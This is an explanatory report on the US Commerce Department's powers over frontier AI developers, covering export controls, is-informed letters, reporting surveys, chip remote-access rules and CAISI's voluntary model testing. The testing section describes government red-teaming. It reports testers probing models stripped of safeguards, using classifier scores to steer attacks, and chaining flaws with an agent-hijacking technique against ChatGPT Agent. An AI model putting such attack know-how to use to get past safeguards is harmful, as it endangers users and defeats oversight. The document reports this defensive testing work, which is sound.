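# The US Commerce Department's authority over advanced AI and its consultations with developers

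## What the Commerce Department can order AI developers to do

The United States Department of Commerce controls exports of civilian technology, gathers information about American industries and houses the national laboratory for measurement and technical standards. Since 2023 it has also dealt more directly than any other federal department with the companies that build the most capable AI. Congress has never put it in charge of AI models, so its officials rely on statutes written with weapons, machine tools and wartime supply in mind, and on testing agreements and requests that a company may turn down. In a private letter in June 2026, they used the export statute to require Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to get a license before giving foreign persons access to two models it had just released. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

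### Models, weights and customers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its developer trains it through a long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model on their own machines without anything further from the developer.

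Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. A customer sends a question or instruction, called a prompt, and the model computes a reply in a data center and sends it back. The customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Export law mostly concerns things that cross a border or change hands, whereas the model stays on the developer's servers. Whether a reply to a foreign customer counts as an export is disputed.

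### BIS and CAISI

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one of two offices in the department that matter for AI developers, controls exports. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler headed it in 2026. Its Export Administration branch writes the rules and decides license applications, and its Export Enforcement branch investigates violations and brings cases. BIS also runs the department's program on foreign-made information technology. It can issue binding rules, require licenses, impose fines and cut a company off from exporting.

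The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models but cannot issue orders. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards laboratory. A developer that gives CAISI early access to a model does so by agreement.

Within the department, CAISI does the technical assessment and BIS holds the legal power. In July 2026, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis before it acted against Anthropic. He answered that the assessment function sits elsewhere in the department, and he named CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI's testers cannot compel a company to do anything, but their findings may reach officials who can.

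### Export licensing

The department's strongest power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which BIS carries out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The act requires the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items subject to US jurisdiction, and the central grant of this authority is in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it. Items include software and technology as well as goods. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, so neither term describes a sale from one American to another. The act separately covers Americans' activities, anywhere in the world, in support of nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

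An exporter may need a license for any of three reasons. The item may be on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive products, and be bound for a destination for which BIS requires a license. The exporter may know that the buyer or the intended use falls under one of the EAR's prohibitions, whatever the item is. Or BIS may tell the exporter individually that it needs a license. The list has been of little use for controlling AI models because the entry for model weights was to come from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding.

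The act also covers some releases inside the United States, known as deemed exports. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If BIS controls source code for a given country, a San Francisco company may need a license before an engineer from that country, working in its office on a visa, can open the file. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that giving someone access to model weights is probably also a release, so a developer could need a license to share weights with its own foreign researchers.

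According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, a criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. As of January 2025, the maximum administrative fine, which needs no criminal conviction, was $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar limit rises with inflation. The criminal and administrative maximums apply to each violation, so a company with many foreign customers could quickly face very large fines. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction under the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to take part in an export with it. To stop an imminent violation, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without hearing the company first, and can generally renew it.

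### The power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to equip the Truman administration for the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missiles to baby formula. The act is best known for letting the government direct industrial production, but the part relevant to AI developers is section 705, which lets the President demand information. The President has delegated this power through Executive Order 13603, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

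BIS only needs to be studying some part of the industrial base to send a survey to private individuals or organizations. A 2025 Department of Commerce notice lists the usual subjects, including employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and development, and export controls, and describes the obligation to respond as "Mandatory." In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced a survey of about 500 entities on the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. The survey power is not limited to older industries. Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

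BIS can use Section 705 to require developers to answer its questions, but not to delay a model, restrict who uses it or make the developer change it. The act restricts publication of what companies submit in confidence, so the public learns less than officials do.

In the first week of December 2026, the department's only general power to make AI developers answer questions was also days from expiring. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list section 705 among the few exempt provisions. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of that autumn's stopgap spending law, extends it to December 11, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* names the act among the laws the measure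 covers. The stopgap became law on September 2, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

### Foreign-made information technology

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it if the technology comes from a company owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk to the United States. Violations carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison,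 and civil fines similar in size to those under ECRA.

BIS used this power in 2024 to bar the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, and has also used it to regulate connected cars. The eCFR's *"Is-informed" notices* reproduces a provision of the car rules that lets BIS notify importers and manufacturers individually, so private notices are not unique to export control. In October 2025 four congressional committee chairmen urged BIS to act in other high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment and subsea cables, and at the July 2026 hearing one House member complained that it had not.

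The order is poorly suited to regulating American AI developers. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the order as aimed at imports. It could in principle cover a Chinese model sold in the United States, but seemingly not a model that an American company built at home and sells abroad.

### How an ordinary export license works

A company unsure whether its product needs a license can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify the item, which should take 14 days, or request an advisory opinion, which should take 30. If the product needs a license, the company applies for one at no charge. The rules in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, current as of March 2026, set out what happens after a company applies.

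BIS has nine days from registering a license application to check it. In that time it can ask for missing documents, return the application because no license is necessary, approve it, warn the applicant that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to other agencies. The State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list of concerns that includes sanctions, terrorism and missile technology. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support them. An agency that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

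When the agencies disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. An applicant can present information in person to the first, the Operating Committee, at an open session. After that, only officials debate the case.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy recommend | 30 | 39 |
| First dispute stage | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14, then 5 to object | 58 |
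| Second dispute stage | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority | 11, then 5 to object | 74 |
| Third dispute stage | Export Administration Review Board, by majority | 11, then 5 to object | 90 |
| Last resort | The President | no limit in the rules | |

The 90-day total comes from an order President Clinton issued in 1995. The White House told Congress at the time that the order required officials to resolve every application, or refer it to him, within that time, and gave the other departments the right to review any application. The wait can be longer because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends checking a foreign buyer, seeking assurances from another government or, with the applicant's agreement, waiting for more information.

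If BIS intends to deny a license application, it must notify the applicant in writing within five days of deciding. The notice gives the legal basis, any changes that might allow approval, the name of an official to contact and the procedure for appeal. It also gives the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal within the department.

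An approved license normally lasts four years and may carry conditions, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to maintain processes for informing people, "individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation, that they need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has included this power in several provisions of the Export Administration Regulations, nine of which are listed in a 2024 BIS text.

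Under section 744.22, the provision BIS cited to Anthropic, BIS can require a license for exports that it concludes carry "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work in one of the countries the section covers, which include China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran. BIS imposes the requirement by writing to the exporter and naming the exports that now need a license, which can include items that are not on the Commerce Control List. The section does not require BIS to warn the company, hear its side, explain the evidence or set an end date. The requirement takes effect immediately, and even a shipment already on its way must stop until BIS licenses it.

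The company can then apply for a license, which starts the ordinary procedure of agency review, with reasons given for a denial and a right of appeal. But the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications with a presumption of denial under its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The exports stay blocked while the application is pending.

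Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. "We don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process," he said. ECRA is less clear, because it directs the Secretary to carry out a list of duties "in consultation with" those three departments, and one of those duties is maintaining the process for individual notices. This could mean that Commerce must consult them only about how the process works, or that it must also consult them about each letter. Kessler's account follows the first reading.

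Before 2026, BIS had used the letters mostly for computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes fairly regular letters to American makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. Each letter required licenses for dealings with particular parties in China, and a public rule often followed. Letters appeal to officials because a published rule takes time to write, and anyone who reads the draft can rush shipments out before it takes effect. A letter reaches one exporter immediately and can describe the worrying transaction exactly. These advantages are clearest when the letter names only a few buyers. A letter that covers every foreign user of a product is closer to a general rule, but is issued with less publicity.

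### What the public gets to see

Most federal agencies make rules by notice and comment. They publish a draft, take public comments, and issue a final rule with reasons that answer the main objections. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes does this. In July 2024, it published *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a draft rule proposing new controls on foreign "military-support end users," and companies could object before any controls became binding.

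BIS follows that procedure by choice. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most of what the department does under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The exemption removes the duty to take comments and the usual way for a company to ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision. It does not cover civil fines, for which ECRA requires notice and a chance of a hearing. A developer facing a fine therefore has stronger procedural rights than one that needs a license to serve its foreign customers, although the second may stand to lose far more. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the federal government on procedure, addressed the fairness of export proceedings under ECRA's predecessor in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export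 Control Proceedings* (1991).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a general rule quickly by making it an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comments and can be revised afterward. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), an interim final rule, introduced the military-intelligence controls that BIS invoked against Anthropic. The public can read the full text of such a rule. Before any amendment to the EAR, the President must also notify two congressional committees of the proposal and explain the reasons for it.

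An individual order binds only the parties it names. BIS publishes its temporary denial orders, so outsiders can learn who has lost export privileges and what BIS accuses them of. BIS does not publish is-informed letters, and because a letter amends no regulation, the duty to notify Congress does not appear to apply. ECRA requires the Secretary to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, but that wording is vague. Outsiders could read the June 2026 letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

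The least visible tool is the informal request, in which an official asks a company to delay a release or limit who can use a model. The request may leave no document, and the company has nothing to appeal because it is legally free to refuse. Such requests matter more in AI than in many other industries because no federal statute in force in December 2026 lets the Commerce Department license the release of a model inside the United States. ECRA applies to exports and to foreign persons, section 705 only lets the department obtain information, and Executive Order 13873 concerns technology from foreign adversaries. Bills that would fill this gap were still before Congress. Just Security's analysis concluded in June that without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have nothing to use except one-off private directives.

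Despite this gap, the department can still use its export power to restrict developers, because nearly every frontier model has foreign users. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the President's June 2026 order, which set up a voluntary system for showing models to officials before release. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers who do not come forward now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how widely a model spreads.

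## Published rules on training reports, model weights and remote computing, 2023 to 2026

The department acts through published rules as well as private letters and requests. BIS published three on advanced AI between 2024 and 2026. One, which BIS never finalized, proposed that developers report their largest training runs. Another put some model weights under export control, but BIS never enforced it. The latest, which took effect in November 2026, limits the rental of advanced chips abroad by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

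### Reporting large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information on an ongoing basis from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule for collecting this information (Federal Register, 2024).

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has many possible uses and contains at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards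 against those uses.

Developers can hardly know before training whether a model will fit that description, but they know roughly how much computation they plan to use. The proposal therefore applied the reporting requirement to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

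An operation here is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13). A model with 50 billion parameters would need more than 300 trillion tokens, so a model near the definition's minimum size would be unlikely to trigger a report.

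The time this takes depends on the number of chips. The table is based on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate, so the last column is based on 40 percent of it.

| Chips | Time to 10^26 operations at peak | At 40 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,170 years | 7,900 years |
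| 10,000 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 11.6 days | 29 days |

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day run would cost about $140 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips is also right at the proposal's separate threshold for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold and wrote that the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use."

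The proposal would have required a company to email BIS each quarter if it planned to start a training run above the threshold, or to acquire a large enough cluster, within the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one.

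The questions would have covered the company's training activities, who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected both from theft or tampering. BIS would also have asked for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and for any steps the company had taken in response. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year responding. The proposal would not have required developers to get BIS's approval before training or releasing a model.

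### The legal basis and end of the reporting proposal

BIS relied on its survey power under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so it had to present AI models as a defense supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know whether American developers could provide models reliable and secure enough for such work.

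That argument adequately explains the questions about production and security, but it is less convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the test results would show whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter such dangers. When it announced the proposal, however, BIS said the information would be vital for ensuring that the technology met strict standards of safety and reliability, which sounds more like the aim of a safety regulator.

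Critics of the order objected that Congress had passed the act to secure supplies, not to supervise the safety of commercial software. The government could point to the act's broad wording, since Section 705 lets the President seek information from "any person" as needed to administer the act, and the definition of national defense includes homeland security.

The public had 30 days to comment, until October 11, 2024. BIS asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive." Comments might change those details, but the order already set much of what companies would have to report. The public could have read the general questions but not the companies' confidential replies.

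President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information, but it did not change section 705. BIS had used that power on January 26, 2024, before it proposed the rule, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement. While section 705 remains in force, BIS could survey developers again without first writing a new regulation.

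### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

A week before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same threshold to require licenses for model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the Commerce Control List under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes this as a worldwide license requirement for exporting, reexporting or transferring those weights. The rule imposed a similar requirement on advanced computing chips.

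The control did not cover models whose weights were already public, or closed models at or below the threshold. Excluding published models was practical because an export license cannot restrict access to a file that is already public. It also let a developer avoid the control by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download.

The entry also controlled a model's weights but not its answers, so it affected where developers could store and run their models. A developer would have needed a license or an exception to copy a covered model to a data center in Japan, for example. The rule left ordinary online use largely alone, because a customer in Japan who sent prompts to a server in Oregon would have received no weights.

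The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave national security and foreign policy as its reasons for the AI diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) quotes the stated aim of a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. BIS's summary of the rule also describes new exceptions meant to ease chip exports to destinations that raised no national security or foreign policy concerns.

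*U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) cites news reports that Biden officials had consulted President-elect Trump's team on the rule. The rule still did not survive the change of administration.

The public could comment only after BIS had issued the rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Comments were due the same day. Companies had four months to object, but BIS would have had no time to consider the last comments before compliance began.

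On May 13, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would abandon the rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS said it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, tell its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule's effects.

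The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, though some accounts say it rescinded the rule then. The formal rescission came in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS wrote there that it had never enforced the rule and was now formalizing the rescission announced in May 2025.

The unenforced text stayed in the regulations. When BIS sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026, the control list still formally contained an entry for the weights of large closed models, although BIS cited a different provision. Exporters also had trouble telling which parts of the rule still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, this uncertainty lasted until the November rule.

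The November rule removed the weights entry and several license exceptions, but BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing. It also kept the worldwide reach of the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Since November 19, BIS has had no list entry specifically for model weights, so its main remaining tools are its controls on uses and users and its individual letters.

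### Remote access to advanced chips

The rest of the November rule concerns a gap in US hardware controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data center elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself.

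The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies wherever the data center is, so it covers a Malaysian or French facility that serves such a customer on a large enough scale.

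BIS set the scale at 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The chip assumed in the table above would score 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the limit. At peak speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore far below the computing power a company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, though 750 chips can run existing models for many users.

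The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. BIS also says that an owner or operator that begins serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived must obtain a license for the change. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products on shopping sites or posts on social media, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security.

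Data centers that already provided such services when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," which is presumably a serious threat to a business that regularly needs new chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is better for applicants than the presumption of denial under the provision it used against Anthropic.

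A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

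The rule also covers chip manufacturers. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centers unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Under the new text, manufacturers have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in a country subject to a license requirement.

### The legal theory of the remote access rule

BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet. An alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely reversing it.

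Under the new rule, BIS regulates the chips according to their intended use, and the rental itself is still not an export. Sending a chip to a Malaysian data center is an export, and BIS can require a license based on how the data center will use it. If the chip is already in Malaysia, BIS can treat a change from permitted to restricted use as an in-country transfer. The regulations already contained many controls based on end use, and BIS described this one as a "logical extension" of existing limits on chip exports.

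This approach works only if the chip has left the United States. A Chinese company renting the same chips in Virginia would seem to fall outside the rule, since no one has exported them and an "in-country transfer" means a transfer within a foreign country. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House but not the Senate.

The theory is also harder to apply to data centers that were already serving Chinese customers. If an operator lawfully received its chips and has not changed how it uses them, it is unclear which new transaction requires a license. That may be why BIS used the rule to threaten those operators with future restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable."

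### Who wrote the remote access rule

BIS justified the rule on the grounds that companies could use rented chips to train or run models that help design weapons, conduct cyberespionage or spread disinformation. It called these systems "Super Intelligence" because another executive order, 14434, had replaced the term "artificial intelligence."

The accompanying press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was more unusual. It described the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Agencies regularly shape one another's rules, but the agency with the legal power normally presents the rule as its own. The press release does not mention State, Defense or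 Energy, the three departments that ECRA tells Commerce to consult.

Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was completing the rule and might use it to answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Treasury and White House officials drafted the text and Commerce prepared it for publication. Neither account shows how much of the policy Commerce itself chose.

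Treasury and Commerce were then in a public dispute over Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. On November 16, the day the rule became public, President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. In a letter announced the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce of refusing to close the remote access loophole and of resisting Treasury, State and Defense over Megaspeed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026).

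Commerce defended its record in a joint statement with the Justice Department, ABC News reported, saying it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The rule had support from Republicans in Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called it an important step in protecting America's lead in AI.

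Companies had no formal chance to comment before the rule took effect. Commerce cited ECRA as its authority for skipping that step, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Industry had expected some of the changes, but Morrison Foerster noted that others were unexpected and would have major effects on a broad range of businesses.

Companies had three days between the rule's release and its effective date, and a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit. They can submit comments until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before existing data centers must have their licenses. BIS does not have to answer the comments before that licensing deadline. The comments go to BIS, although BIS says other officials wrote the rule.

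## The testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The department's oldest standing channel to AI developers is a testing program run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers let the office examine their models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

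### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute after the October 2023 executive order that also led to the reporting proposal. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced a memorandum of understanding with each of the first two companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release." The institute and the companies would study how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

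The testing continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the institute's future looked doubtful for a time. That February, Fortune (2025) reported on unconfirmed plans to cut staff at NIST. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

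In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Lutnick had explained the idea at an awards ceremony on May 27. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it."

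The new mandate directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gives CAISI more competitive tasks, which are to compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and represent the United States abroad in opposing what the mandate calls burdensome regulation of American technology.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Its earlier agreements with frontier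 developers were with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST did not disclose which of their terms had changed.

In autumn 2026 the office took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI. Its mandate stayed much the same.

### How a test works

CAISI's tests depend on what developers are willing to provide. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a model with safeguards fails to help with a cyberattack, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing. Removing the safeguards lets them measure the skill directly. They can then test the safeguards separately by trying to get past them.

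In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described the access it gave American and British government testers. They received several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, and early versions of its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also supplied documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and the detailed content rules. The testers could see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell when an attack was getting closer to success.

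CAISI's specialists do much of the testing. Other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials could draw on secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers' methods. However, the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* puts the center in charge of unclassified evaluations only. Since August 2026, other agencies have run a separate classified process for cyber capabilities.

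CAISI shares its results with the developer privately, sometimes before testing ends. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example from July 2025 involving ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's design, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

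Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. One of the testers' attacks led the company to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

### The evaluation of OpenAI's o1

The fullest public account of a test under the agreements is the American and British institutes' December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 model. Before OpenAI released the model, the two teams separately tested it for a limited period on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and shared their initial findings with the company (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

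For the hacking tests, the American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the player must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The team connected o1 to a virtual computer with standard security tools. The model wrote a command, the computer ran it, and the model used the result to choose its next command. An attempt failed if the model did not submit the hidden text within 100 messages.

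The team gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and calculated both the share of challenges it solved at least once and its average success rate per attempt. The British team used 47 challenges it had selected itself, most of them unpublished, and sorted them by difficulty.

| Hacking test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
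| US: average single attempt | 35% | 30% |
| UK: "technical non-expert" tasks, ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

On the first measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The teams' formula for statistical error gives a margin of about eight percentage points on each score, so the lead could be partly due to chance. In the British results, o1 did no better than the best older model at either level.

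The scores may also understate what o1 could do. The early version had trouble using tools, and the testers had to adjust their software to help it recover from errors. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. To judge how the results might apply to real attacks, specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read through records of the attempts.

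The two institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release." They had measured some of the model's capabilities, and OpenAI still decided whether to release it.

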